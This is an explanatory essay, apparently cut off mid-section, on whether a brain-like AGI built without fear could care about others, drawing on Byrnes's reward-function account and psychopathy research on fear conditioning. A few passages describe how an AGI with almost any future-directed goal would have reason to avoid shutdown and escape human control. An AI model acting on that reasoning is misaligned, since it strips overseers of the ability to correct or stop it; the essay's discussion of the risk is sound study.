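# Could a brain-like AGI care about others if it were built without fear?

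## The question, and what "without fear" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a proposed form that would run learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Nobody has built one, but anyone who does will have to decide which of the brain's innate drives to copy, and fear is an obvious one to leave out. Whether the resulting machine could still care about people depends on a question that psychologists have long disputed. One view is that human conscience is learned anxiety about punishment, so a person born with too little fear may grow up without a conscience. The other is that concern for others can develop from attachment to particular people and empathy with them, without any need for fear.

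Both views are about humans. Applying either to a machine requires some caution, because "fear" refers to several different signals in the brain, and because people easily confuse caring about others with restraint or prudence.

### A learner whose drives someone has to write

The account of brain-like AGI that bears most directly on the question comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. The first group, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is close to noise early in life and becomes useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds what the genome specifies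 in advance, such as how to vomit, when to get goosebumps, and that leaning over a precipice is bad. It also steers the Learning Subsystem by sending it reward signals. On this account, the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, and a squirrel buries nuts largely because its brainstem rewards nut-burying.

In engineering terms, this arrangement is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, the label Byrnes uses in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). The system learns a model of the world and uses it to try out plans before acting. The critic learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and the actor picks plans that the critic rates highly. Which plans it picks therefore depends heavily on the reward function, which scores what happens as good or bad. In people, the reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good,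 and in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* Byrnes traces all human desires back to it, including compassion and justice. In a machine, the reward function would be part of the source code, and the programmers could write whatever they liked there.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn to predict human text. Byrnes thinks that both their abilities and their comparative decency come mostly from this imitation. A brain-like AGI would not get either from learning to predict human text.

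The neuroscience is open to dispute. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". As support, the article cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect a large store of special-purpose instructions. Byrnes himself thinks that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The design question remains whichever account of the cortex is right, because a machine that learns from reward needs a reward function.

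Byrnes sorts the drives that an artificial Steering Subsystem could contain by whether intelligence needs them. Curiosity seems necessary, at least early in training, and a built-in tendency to attend to human speech may be too. Other human drives and reactions are unnecessary, including sympathy, guilt, hunger, pain and the fear of spiders. A designer could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one for raising a bank balance. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require social instincts because some intelligent people lack the usual ones. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths he has known, and S.M., a patient with no amygdala who, as he describes her, more or less lacks negative social emotions. His personal acquaintances are weak evidence, though one clear case would be enough to support the claim. He concludes that social instincts will be missing by default, because engineers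 rushing to build capable systems don't need to understand them. The same is presumably true of most of fear. A brain-like AGI could therefore lack fear either by choice or because its designers didn't bother to include it.

Byrnes's own research, by contrast, aims to find out how human social drives work and then write something like them into the reward function. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) concentrates on two of these drives. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good, or the displeasure of thinking that the friend feels bad. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself, and Byrnes thinks it leads people to feel pride, form a self-image and internalise social norms.

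He does not want a faithful copy, and thinks teenage angst, bloodlust, status-seeking and spite could be left out. In his model, the same circuitry produces sympathy for friends and, with its sign flipped, pleasure in the suffering of enemies. A programmer could prevent that spite by permanently fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". But he warns that a machine missing a major human emotion may be worse at briefly simulating other people's feelings, which his compassion circuit relies on.

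### Why a designer might cut fear as well

Byrnes does not include fear among the things to cut, but a designer might add it to the list. Fear keeps an animal alive, and a machine strongly attached to its own survival might resist being shut down. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who wants to build machines modelled on the cortex, reasons in a similar way. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which Byrnes admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins locates greed and self-preservation in the "old brain" and sees no danger in reproducing the cortex alone. Frightened animals also attack, and a designer may not want a machine that lashes out when cornered. And if such machines can suffer, terror is among the first things one would want to spare them.

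The argument from self-preservation is weaker than it looks. Byrnes replies to Hawkins that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself, that a working AGI will also have a Steering Subsystem, and that the danger depends on what goes into it. The danger also does not require fear. Without fear, a machine would not value survival for its own sake, but if it wants almost anything in the distant future, it still has a reason to keep running, because it cannot bring that about once it is off. The bank-balance drive contains no fear, yet Byrnes expects it to give a capable machine a motive to escape human control.

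### Five signals that go by the name

A designer who decides to leave out fear still has to specify which signals to leave out. An aversive signal is any internal signal that marks a state or action as bad and pushes the agent away from it. The term "fear-like" can cover most aversive signals, as well as one thing that is not strictly aversive.

On the narrowest reading, fear means only innate reactions to danger to oneself. An expanding dark shape in a mouse's upper field of view is often a diving bird, and a mouse will run or freeze even if it has never met one. According to Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, cells in the superior colliculus, a sensory structure in the midbrain, accumulate evidence that something is approaching. Cells in the periaqueductal grey, another midbrain region, read out the total and, when it passes a threshold, trigger flight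 or freezing, depending on whether a hiding place is near. Byrnes explains that the detector cannot sit in the cortex because the cortex learns its own categories, so the genome cannot fix in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent a looming shape. The separation is not complete, though, since Adolphs notes that the colliculus needs input from the visual cortex to respond. Deleting this kind of machinery from a robot would remove some fast reflexes but would not affect what the robot had learned about danger by other means.

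Much of what people call fear is learned. In the laboratory procedure long known as fear conditioning, an animal hears a tone shortly before a shock, and after a few pairings the tone alone makes it freeze. This learning allows the animal to respond before the harm occurs. LeDoux, who spent much of his career mapping the brain pathways involved, now prefers the name "threat conditioning" (*As soon as there was life, there was danger*, 2022).

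Byrnes extends the idea from tones to thoughts. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a debt or a colleague, so he proposes learned predictors called Thought Assessors. They take in the person's current thoughts and forecast what the innate circuits are about to do, such as raise goosebumps, bring on tears or start an escape. In Asterisk's example, a scientist feels ashamed after blundering in front of a colleague whose work he admires, although no innate circuit could recognise a scientist. When the forecast is punishment, the unpleasant state that comes with it is anticipatory anxiety, which the psychologist David Lykken's theory treats as the basis of conscience.

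A machine might predict punishment without being in an unpleasant state. The critic in an actor-critic system assigns lower value to plans similar to those that have led to penalties. It would still do this if a designer removed every innate reaction to predators and heights, so a machine without fear reflexes could still expect punishment.

Arousal is harder to classify. It is the momentary alerting of body and brain that marks a situation as important, and both a winning goal and a near miss on the road produce it. LeDoux separates it from fear. In passages quoted in a 2026 review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence*, he writes that a creature without words can feel aroused but needs the word "fear" to feel fear. Threat circuits do raise arousal, though, and a designer who reduced it to make a machine calm might lose more than intended. In Byrnes's notes, how much we want someone's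 approval depends on how much arousal accompanies our thoughts of them. If he is right, a machine with flat arousal would not care much what anyone thought of it.

Watching a friend in pain is also unpleasant, though the danger is to the friend. This displeasure is the negative half of Sympathy Reward. A machine without it could still enjoy its friends' happiness, but would have no direct reason to mind their pain, except insofar as it replaced that happiness. Removing this displeasure is the clearest way a rule such as "no aversive signals" would damage concern for others, and a designer who only wanted to avoid self-preservation would have no reason to remove it. Whether a brain can produce the signal at all without using some of the machinery of its own fear and pain is a separate question.

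In the most extreme sense, "without fear" means without negative reward of any kind. Byrnes gives an extreme case in which the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returns zero, and the program emits random outputs forever. Allowing positive rewards and banning only negative ones is less drastic than it sounds, because the zero point is often arbitrary. Suppose an agent scores −10 for each moment of injury, 0 for idleness and +5 for useful activity, and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. Adding 10 to every score removes the negative numbers, but it also raises the value of every course of action by the same amount, 10/(1 − γ). The agent therefore chooses exactly as before, and still avoids injury because injury now scores 0 and idleness scores 10. (The equivalence fails if the agent can end its task early, since every extra step now adds reward.) To remove the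 aversion, the designer would have to score injury the same as idleness, and the agent would then avoid injury only because of the opportunities it would miss. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others has something that works as an aversive signal, so a machine that is supposed to get anything done cannot be fearless in this sense.

### Threat responses and felt fear

So far the signals have been described by what they do, but fear is also a feeling. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine (2016) argue that the feeling and the reaction come from different circuits. They attribute the threat response (freezing, fleeing, and changes in the heart and hormones) to mostly subcortical circuits, including the amygdala, that work largely without consciousness. They attribute the feeling to the cortical networks for attention and working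 memory that support conscious experience of any kind. They would reserve the word "fear" for the feeling that goes with a present or imminent threat, and "anxiety" for when the threat is uncertain or distant.

LeDoux and Pine offer four lines of evidence that felt fear and threat responses come from different brain systems. What people report feeling correlates poorly with what their bodies and behaviour do. Patients with amygdala damage can still feel fear and panic. Threats shown too briefly to be consciously seen activate the amygdala and set off bodily responses in people who report no fear. "Blindsight" patients, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field, react in the same way to threats they are not aware of seeing. The poor correlation is the weakest evidence, because noisy measures of a single process would also correlate poorly. The work on unseen threats is stronger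 because it shows that a threat response can occur without felt fear, and the amygdala patients show the converse. LeDoux and Pine do not treat the two systems as independent, since the threat circuits raise arousal, which affects working memory and so influences the feeling.

Not everyone accepts the division. According to the review *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, Michael Fanselow, another specialist, uses "fear" to mean the activation of the whole defensive system, with the subjective part as one component among several. One published reply to LeDoux and Pine is titled *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear*. Adolphs avoids the dispute by treating emotions as functional states that coordinate behaviour, whether or not anybody feels them. He adds that an engineer would build their typical features into an artificial system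 that needed a level of control between rigid reflex and slow, deliberate planning.

The functional sense of fear matters most for how a machine behaves. The feeling matters to a designer who worries about suffering. If felt fear comes from working out that one is in danger, as the two-system view holds, then a machine with no threat circuits but a good understanding of its own situation might still have most of what the feeling requires. The distinction between function and feeling also affects how to read studies of people. A weak sweat response to a warning tone, a low score on an anxiety questionnaire and a missing amygdala are different deficits, and a person with one of them may not have the others.

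### Caring, conscience and caution

Caring means wanting another's good for its own sake, not as a means to reward or safety for oneself. A man who steals from his sister to pay a gambling debt may feel wretched about what it does to her and still steal again next month, because he cares about her but cannot resist. Conscience is the disposition to hold back from wrongdoing, and to feel bad and make amends after it, when nobody is watching. Someone who finds a stranger's wallet on an empty street and mails it back, annoyed at the errand and not curious about the owner, has a conscience but little warmth. Caution is sensitivity to what might go wrong. A swindler who looks for cameras has plenty of it, while a father who jumps into a flooded river after his child without checking the current has almost none.

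A powerful machine that lost only its caution might do great harm while meaning well. Psychologists have mostly studied the opposite problem, too much sensitivity to threat. *The risks of unconcern* argues for also studying too little sensitivity, which can be harmful too.

Much of the evidence about people with little fear comes from research on psychopathy. Díaz-Vázquez, López-Romero and Romero (2024), in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, define psychopathy as a cluster of interpersonal traits such as superficial charm and grandiosity, affective traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, an irresponsible and impulsive lifestyle, and arguably antisocial behaviour. The diagnosis applies only to adults. In children, researchers study callous-unemotional traits, which *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits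 to Emotional Stimuli?* describes as a lack of remorse and guilt, a callous lack of empathy, shallow emotion and little concern about doing well at things that matter.

Low fear is not part of either definition. It comes in with the triarchic model of 2009. *Callous and Unemotional Traits as Precursors to the Development of Female Psychopathy* summarises that model as dividing psychopathy into disinhibition (impulsiveness and poor control), boldness (tolerance of danger and the unfamiliar) and meanness (deficient empathy and little interest in close attachments). These correspond roughly to failures of restraint, caution and caring, although a disinhibited person may still feel guilty afterwards. Because the model treats them as separate dimensions, finding that a group of psychopaths is both fearless and callous does not show that the fearlessness caused the callousness.

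## Conscience as learned fear of punishment

The best-known argument that low fear causes a lack of conscience grew out of experiments on rats and electric shock. O. Hobart Mowrer, an American learning theorist, held that a child learns to leave the biscuits alone by the same process that a rat learns to leave a lever alone. Other psychologists used his account of punishment to explain conscience, and in the 1950s David Lykken tested this explanation on prison inmates.

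### From punishment to restraint

Suppose a boy takes a biscuit before dinner and his father shouts at him. The shout frightens him, and he comes to associate some of that fear with whatever came just before it: the sight of the tin, the feel of his arm reaching, the thought of taking a biscuit. The next time he has that thought, he feels anxious. If he puts his hand back in his pocket, the anxiety fades, and the relief rewards him for holding back, much as food rewards a rat for pressing a lever. After enough repetitions he leaves the tin alone even when nobody else is in the kitchen, because the impulse to take a biscuit is now enough to make him afraid.

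Psychologists call this passive avoidance, or learning what not to do. In active avoidance, an animal learns to do something to avoid a shock, such as run to the far end of a cage when a light comes on. In *Punishment*, Solomon (1964) quotes a passage in which Mowrer treats the two as one process. In both, the animal learns to fear certain cues and then learns whatever behaviour reduces the fear, but in passive avoidance the animal's own behaviour produces the cues.

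Relief from the fear matters as much as the fear itself. Solomon imagines a hungry rat that presses a lever for food and gets a brief, strong shock. The rat lets go within a fifth of a second and freezes, and afterwards the sight and touch of the lever frighten it. He expected this restraint to wear off soon after the shocks stopped, because the fear would fade and nothing else would keep the rat away. If the shock instead continued until the rat huddled in a corner, the rat would also learn to relieve its fear by huddling. It would then have to unlearn both the fear and the huddling before it pressed again. Solomon had not yet run the experiment when he made these predictions.

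Other theorists explained the same behaviour without fear. James Dinsmoor argued that the cues before a punishment become aversive and that the animal repeats whatever removes them, so his theory doesn't need a state called anxiety. Robert Woodworth and Harold Schlosberg thought the attraction of safety was a sufficient motive. The choice between these accounts matters a good deal for a machine. The critic in an actor-critic system works roughly as Dinsmoor describes and needs no anxious state. But if Mowrer is right that the anxiety itself produces the restraint, a designer who removed the anxiety would also remove the restraint.

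Solomon and his colleagues extended the idea from lever experiments to temptation. They offered puppies horsemeat and dry laboratory pellets, and swatted them with a rolled-up newspaper if they ate the meat. In early observations, puppies trained this way ate pellets eagerly but would starve to death if the forbidden meat was all they had.

The experimenters then varied the timing of the swat. In a version that Mowrer described in 1960, some puppies were swatted as they approached the meat and others only after they had eaten a good part of it. Later, the hungry puppies were left alone with the meat. Those punished early held out for a long time and showed little sign of distress when they finally ate, while those punished late were upset after eating. In a controlled experiment that Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac published in 1968, the swat came immediately, five seconds or fifteen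 seconds after the puppy touched the meat. The immediate group resisted the meat for about two weeks on average, the five-second group for about eight days, and the fifteen-second group for only a few minutes.

These results fit the theory well. Anxiety attaches to whatever the puppy is doing when the swat arrives, so an early swat makes approaching the meat frightening, which looks like resistance to temptation, and a late one makes having eaten it frightening, which looks like guilt. But the resemblance to guilt is weak, because a puppy that cowers after stealing meat may simply expect another swat, and it makes no amends. The theory is also hard to extend to children, because the delays that worked on the puppies were short. A mother who finds a broken vase when she gets home from work is hours too late by comparison. If her punishment attaches anxiety to breaking vases, it must do so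 largely because her words bring the act back to the child's mind.

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, based a general theory of crime on this kind of conditioning. He argued that conscience builds up over many such episodes, and that extraverts tend to be harder to socialise because they acquire conditioned responses poorly. He saw psychopaths as an extreme case. Gordon Trasler, another British psychologist, emphasised passive avoidance. He also thought that a parent's withdrawal of approval can cause a child intense anxiety, so the punishment need not hurt physically. This makes the theory more plausible for ordinary families, but the punishment only works on a child who already wants the parent's approval.

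### Lykken's three tests

Lykken's version was narrower than Eysenck's. He thought that psychopaths learn normally and are deficient only in acquiring anxiety. This fitted the clinical description by Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped most later definitions of psychopathy. According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, Cleckley described the typical psychopath as "incapable of anxiety", and later researchers saw a further clue in psychopathic offenders' high rate of reoffending, which suggested that the prospect of more punishment did not deter them.

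Lykken (1957) reasoned that people with such a defect should show little anxiety in situations that make others anxious, and should do badly at any avoidance learning that depends on anxiety. To find them, he asked psychologists at several institutions to compare inmates diagnosed as psychopathic against 14 criteria from Cleckley. The inmates who fitted best became his "primary" group, and others with the same diagnosis who fitted less well became a "neurotic" group. Each inmate group had about twenty members, including some women. Fifteen people from outside the institutions served as normal controls.

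The questionnaire offered pairs of unpleasant activities, one tedious and the other frightening or embarrassing, and asked which the person would rather put up with. The primary group chose the frightening or embarrassing ones more often than the controls did. On the standard anxiety scales of the day, the neurotic inmates stood out with high scores. This difference between the two inmate groups shows that a diagnosis of psychopathy did not by itself mean low anxiety.

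Lykken also measured sweating. He followed a buzzer with an electric shock and recorded how much the buzzer alone came to raise the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweat. Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025), in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, summarise the result as a weaker response in psychopaths anticipating shock. The evidence may be less clear than that summary suggests. Blain's 1974 doctoral thesis, *Avoidance-Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders*, reports that the psychopaths in Lykken's 1955 dissertation were if anything slightly more reactive than normal people, though not significantly, and that Lykken himself thought problems of method made the data hard to interpret. Later evidence is stronger. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, a 2025 study of children, cites several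 studies of adult offenders in which psychopaths sweated less while waiting for a shock or a loud noise.

The third test, a "mental maze", became the most influential of the three. Blain describes it in detail. A participant sat in front of four levers and had 20 runs to learn a sequence of 20 correct presses, one at each choice point. At every choice point, one of the three wrong levers gave a strong shock, so someone who made errors at random would get a shock for one error in three. Lykken told participants to learn the sequence, but he did not tell them that they could avoid the shocks by making their errors on the other two wrong levers.

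Lykken hid the second task because people like to do well at whatever an experimenter asks of them. If he had told them to avoid the shocks, a person with no anxiety might have done it out of pride. All three groups learned the correct sequence, which was rewarded, at about the same rate. The controls and the neurotic inmates also learned to avoid the shocked errors, but the primary group did not. Because the primary group failed only at the second task, the result favours Lykken's specific defect over Eysenck's general one.

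In the following decades many researchers described the defect using British psychologist Jeffrey Gray's division of motivation into systems for starting and stopping behaviour. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) set out the model in *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*. A behavioural activation system responds to cues for reward and cues that one can escape punishment by acting. A behavioural inhibition system responds to cues that punishment is coming or that an expected reward is not, and it halts whatever the animal is doing. Each system suppresses the other, and both raise arousal. In 1980 Don Fowles proposed that psychopaths have a normal activation system and a weak inhibition system. He took heart rate as a sign of activation and sweating as a sign of inhibition. This explained why psychopaths awaiting something unpleasant sweated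 less than other people, although their heart rate response was no weaker.

Gray's theory also helps identify which kind of fear conscience would depend on. In the revised theory, as Schneider and colleagues describe it, a separate fight, flight and freeze system handles immediate danger, while the inhibition system handles situations that both offer a reward and threaten harm. Temptation is one of these situations, so the conditioning theory of conscience requires anticipatory anxiety. If a designer removed only the innate reactions to danger, the supposed basis of conscience would remain.

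### The argument, step by step

Put as an argument, the conditioning theory runs as follows:

1. People hold back from wrongdoing when nobody is watching because past punishment has attached anxiety to the impulse.
2. Punishment attaches too little anxiety to the impulses of someone born with too little fear.
3. Nothing else can take the place of that anxiety.
4. Therefore someone born with too little fear grows up without a conscience.

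The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The puppy experiments give the first premise some support, since they show that punishment can produce restraint that lasts when the punisher is absent, but they do not show that human conscience consists mainly of such restraint. The research on psychopaths bears mostly on the second premise. Lykken started with people who seemed to have no conscience and looked for low fear, whereas the argument is about people who start with low fear. A study of prisoners cannot show how many fearless people have grown up decent and stayed out of prison.

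*Childhood Psychopathic Features and Aggression* (Sylvers, 2010) describes Lykken's developmental claim that an average family's punishments, which socialise most children, fail with a fearless child because the child does not fear the consequences. Sylvers tested 88 children aged 7 to 11. Among the white children, but not the Black children, callous-unemotional traits were associated with slower or weaker processing of fearful faces that the children had not yet consciously noticed. The traits were also associated with difficulty processing disgusted faces. A basic defect of temperament should appear more generally across children and be more specific to fear. The study also measured traits and fear at the same age, so it could not show which came first.

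### What adrenaline and lost money changed

In 1964, Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated Lykken's maze experiment with injections of a placebo or adrenaline. The psychopathic participants again failed to learn to avoid the shocks on the placebo, but they did learn on adrenaline, which speeds the heart and produces many of the bodily signs of alarm. At first sight this is the best evidence for the theory, because the adrenaline supplied something like the fear that psychopaths are thought to lack.

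Schachter and Latané recorded heart rate continuously in only eight people, four of them psychopaths. According to Blain, the two groups did not differ on placebo, but the psychopaths' hearts reacted more strongly to adrenaline. Regardless of diagnosis, a strong reaction to the drug predicted a failure to avoid shocks without it. Psychopaths' bodies therefore do not seem to under-react to everything. Adrenaline also raises general arousal rather than fear specifically, so it may have helped by making the errors that led to shocks stand out from the harmless ones.

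Blain extended the drug result with volunteers at a New York state prison. She compared inmates who failed to learn to avoid shocks on placebo but improved with adrenaline with inmates who learned without help. When she tested the first group without the drug a day and a week later, they avoided shocks about as reliably as the men who had never needed it. If that is right, arousal matters more for learning restraint than for exercising it afterwards. But the men who needed adrenaline showed no more signs of psychopathy than the men who didn't. Poor avoidance learning was evidently fairly common among inmates in that prison who were not psychopaths, which weakens any direct inference from failing Lykken's maze to lacking a conscience.

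In 1970 Frank Schmauk varied the punishment in the maze, so that a wrong lever could bring a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", or the loss of some money. Low-anxiety psychopaths did not learn to avoid the shock or the rebuke, but they learned to avoid losing money as well as the controls did. They also sweated less than the controls before a press that might bring a shock or a rebuke, but a normal amount when it might cost them money.

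The psychopaths avoided punishment when their bodies showed that they anticipated it and failed to avoid it otherwise, which is consistent with Lykken's view that anticipation drives avoidance. But the result counts against an inborn inability to anticipate punishment of any sort, because they could anticipate a loss they minded. Their indifference to "wrong" may mean only that they did not care what the experimenter thought of them, which in Byrnes's terms would be a shortage of Approval Reward, not of fear. The finding about money is itself uncertain, since Blain's slow learners also had trouble avoiding financial losses, though her groups were not selected for psychopathy. Older studies of verbal punishment conflict, with psychopaths learning as well as other people or better in some and worse in others.

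### Fear or attention

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, offered a different explanation of why psychopaths ignore punishment. He and his colleagues found that psychopathic people had trouble avoiding losing money mainly in tasks where they could also win it. Newman argued that psychopaths can respond to a threat as strongly as anyone, but once they are pursuing a goal, they don't pause to take in new information, including signs of danger. For example, a psychopathic burglar looking for jewellery might not notice a light going on next door.

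Arnett and colleagues tried to separate this account from Fowles's. They had 63 inmates of a minimum-security prison press buttons as fast as they could under green lights to earn rewards. After a minute, a red light signaled that some presses would now be punished. If low-anxiety psychopaths had a weak inhibition system, they should have sweated less at the warning. If reward activated them too strongly, they should have had faster heart rates and pressed faster during the first minute. If they were bad at switching, they should have sped up after the red light while the others slowed down. The results for heart rate and pressing speed best supported strong activation and poor switching. In a second study, inmates spent the first minute pressing buttons to avoid penalties, and the results didn't clearly support any of the explanations.

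A startle experiment gave more direct evidence. People blink harder when startled if they are expecting something bad, so the strength of the blink can be used to measure fear. Stanford Law School's *New Insights into Psychopathy* describes how Newman's team used it with 125 prisoners. Letters appeared on a screen, and the prisoners knew that a shock would sometimes follow a red letter but never a green one. When the task focused them on the threat, the psychopaths among them showed a normal startle response. When they had to say whether each letter was a capital or lower case, the psychopaths barely reacted to the red ones, while the other prisoners still anticipated the shock.

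This result is hard to reconcile with an inborn lack of fear, because an instruction about where to look could not restore a capacity that a person never had. It fits better with the behaviour that Lykken wanted to explain. A man about to cheat his business partner has nobody telling him to concentrate on the consequences. If a threat affects him only when he happens to be attending to it, it will not restrain him well. On Newman's account, then, punishment may still fail to teach a psychopath, but the cause is how his attention works. The study also depends on treating a blink as a measure of fear, and the Stanford commentary doubts that a blink can represent so complex a state.

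Some experiments have found no weakness in psychopaths' fear learning. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* (2016) reports brain scans of 19 psychopathic prisoners and 31 others, taken while one abstract image always ended with a shock and another never did. The psychopaths learned which image predicted the shock. Those with low anxiety, whom Lykken's theory describes, sweated normally in response to that image, and the psychopaths as a group showed a larger difference in left amygdala response between the two images than the controls did. The study included only ten low-anxiety psychopaths, so it cannot settle much. The control group, strangely, showed no significant amygdala response, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

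Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, found the opposite in an equally small sample. Among 14 highly psychopathic violent offenders, they linked weak fear conditioning to the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy.

In a 2016 review of this literature that included a meta-analysis, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil argued that researchers had been using the word "fear" for several different things. They distinguished automatically detecting and responding to threats from consciously feeling afraid, much as LeDoux and Pine distinguish threat circuits from felt fear. They found evidence that psychopathic people have trouble detecting and responding to threats, but little evidence that they feel less fear. Medical Xpress covered the review under the headline *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger* (2016).

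The review rules out the popular version of the conditioning theory, in which psychopaths do not know what fear is. It does not refute the theory itself, which depends more on the automatic response than on the feeling of fear. A child whose body does not react when he reaches for something forbidden has no anxiety to relieve, even if a dog biting him would frighten him. The review also leaves open why detection fails, so Newman's explanation is still possible.

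Schneider and colleagues studied how people experience fear in an online experiment with 211 members of the public. Participants pressed keys to move towards or away from pleasant and frightening pictures. Those with more interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits were slightly quicker to approach the frightening pictures (a correlation of −0.20 with response time) and rated them less negatively (0.37). The researchers take this as support for the idea that such people partly enjoy fear. The effect is modest, and the sample as a whole found the frightening pictures very unpleasant, with a mean rating of 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the researchers are right, punishment would fail to teach some people because they don't mind the fear it produces, even if their capacity for fear is normal.

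The newest meta-analysis found less evidence of a deficit than the earlier ones, but it has less to do with fear. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, pooled 131 effects from eight studies that had measured psychopathy both by clinical interview and by questionnaire. The average correlation between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks was −0.01. The tasks included sorting emotional expressions, regulating emotion and making decisions. The reviewers left out physiological measurements because too few studies had them, so the result is almost no evidence about sweating before a shock, where the evidence for Lykken has always been strongest. It does suggest that psychopaths have no broad emotional deficit that would include low fear. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated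 Men and Women*, published in July 2026, similarly says that emotional trouble in psychopathy can arise through several processes, not only from a single defect.

The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Many psychopathic offenders respond less to signs of coming punishment, at least while they are focused on something else. It is much less certain that they were born with too little fear. *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness*, a 2024 study of adolescents in maximum-security custody, says there is still limited evidence that fearlessness is the core of psychopathy.

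### Low fear outside prison

Studying people who have not been convicted of anything avoids the problem of looking only at offenders. In *Deficient fear conditioning and self-reported psychopathy*, López, Poy and colleagues (2013) showed 74 students at a Spanish university two neutral faces. The display of one face ended with an electric shock, which the students had rated as highly annoying but not painful. The researchers then checked which psychopathic traits went with a weak sweat response to that face.

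Students who scored high on "fearless dominance", a mixture of social confidence, calm under stress and taste for adventure, acquired less conditioned fear. Scores for "impulsive antisociality", which covers rule-breaking, aggression, blaming others and using people, made no difference. If weak conditioning undermined conscience in the way the theory requires, one would expect to find it among the students who break rules and exploit others, but it appeared among the bold ones instead. Psychologists dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and a student questionnaire is a poor guide to serious wrongdoing, but the result makes it harder to infer a missing conscience directly from poor fear conditioning.

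*Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* (2019) points in the other direction. It links psychopathic traits, by way of weak bodily arousal, to violations of a fairness norm, as Lykken would have predicted. This kind of analysis shows that the three measurements vary together in the expected way, but it cannot show that raising a person's arousal would make them fairer.

### Whether anything else can do the work

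Lykken did not accept the third premise, which turns a risk into a certainty. In his 1995 book *The Antisocial Personalities*, he argued that heroes and psychopaths may start out with the same temperament. A fearless child is hard to bring up because the usual threats don't work. But warm, patient and skilful parents can rely on affection, praise and the child's pride in being thought well of, and the child may become an explorer or a test pilot. In his view, low fear leads to psychopathy when parents rely on punishment or have given up.

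With this qualification, the conclusion becomes that a person born with too little fear will probably grow up without a conscience unless he learns one through something other than fear. Grazyna Kochanska's studies of young children are the main attempt to find out whether a close relationship with a parent can take the place of fear.

Lykken's concession is also a problem for the first premise. If pride and affection can produce a conscience in a fearless child, they presumably help produce one in ordinary children, who are praised and loved as well as scolded. Ordinary conscience would then have more than one source, and nobody has measured how much of it is anxiety. A defender of the conditioning theory might reply that pride is itself a form of anxiety, since a child who enjoys approval must dread losing it. Trasler's remarks about the withdrawal of approval suggest something similar.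 But someone can enjoy a thing without dreading its loss, although the way rewards add up makes the two hard to tell apart from outside. The defender would need evidence that fearless children raised by warm parents behave well only when they are anxious about disapproval, and Lykken's point was that such children are not easily made anxious.

For a brain-like AGI, the premise has to hold for every reward function a programmer could write. That is a far stronger claim than saying it holds for every human upbringing, and nobody has argued for it. A programmer could penalize deception directly, so that the AGI gives it a low value without feeling anxious about it first. A separate problem is whether such a penalty, or an artificial fear of being caught, would still restrain a machine powerful enough to escape punishment.

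### Restraint is not yet caring

Even if all the premises were true, it would follow only that a fearless person lacks restraint that works when nobody is watching, not that he cares about nobody. The mechanism Mowrer described could not produce caring in any case, because its reward is the relief of one's own anxiety. If a boy does not hit his sister because the thought makes him tense, she is safer, but her welfare plays no part in the explanation, since he would be just as tense about walking on a flowerbed if his father had shouted at him about that.

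The argument from low fear to an absence of caring needs another premise, that concern for other people grows out of anxiety about punishment, or at least cannot develop in a person who lacks that anxiety. One could argue that a child whom nobody can restrain may be so hard to live with that he never forms the relationships in which concern develops. That is plausible for some families, but the harm would then come from how other people react to the child, not from a deficit in his capacity for concern. One could also argue that a brain that does not register threats to itself will not register distress in others. This assumes that the two responses share circuitry, which the conditioning theory gives no reason to believe.

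In a small test for her thesis, Blain took inmates who had failed to learn to avoid shocks to themselves and gave them a task in which their errors brought punishment to another person. The men learned to avoid those errors, and they could also learn to cooperate with a partner. If learning to avoid harming others depended on the same process as learning to avoid harm to oneself, they should have failed at both. But the result comes from one unpublished thesis, the men were not especially psychopathic, and they may have had other reasons to spare a fellow participant, such as not wanting to look cruel.

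## People with little fear who still care

Blain's small experiment gave tentative evidence that someone can fail to learn from their own punishment and still care about others. Other researchers have been better placed to test this. If concern for others doesn't depend on fear for oneself, there should be some people who feel hardly any fear but are ordinarily kind, and others who are both anxious and callous.

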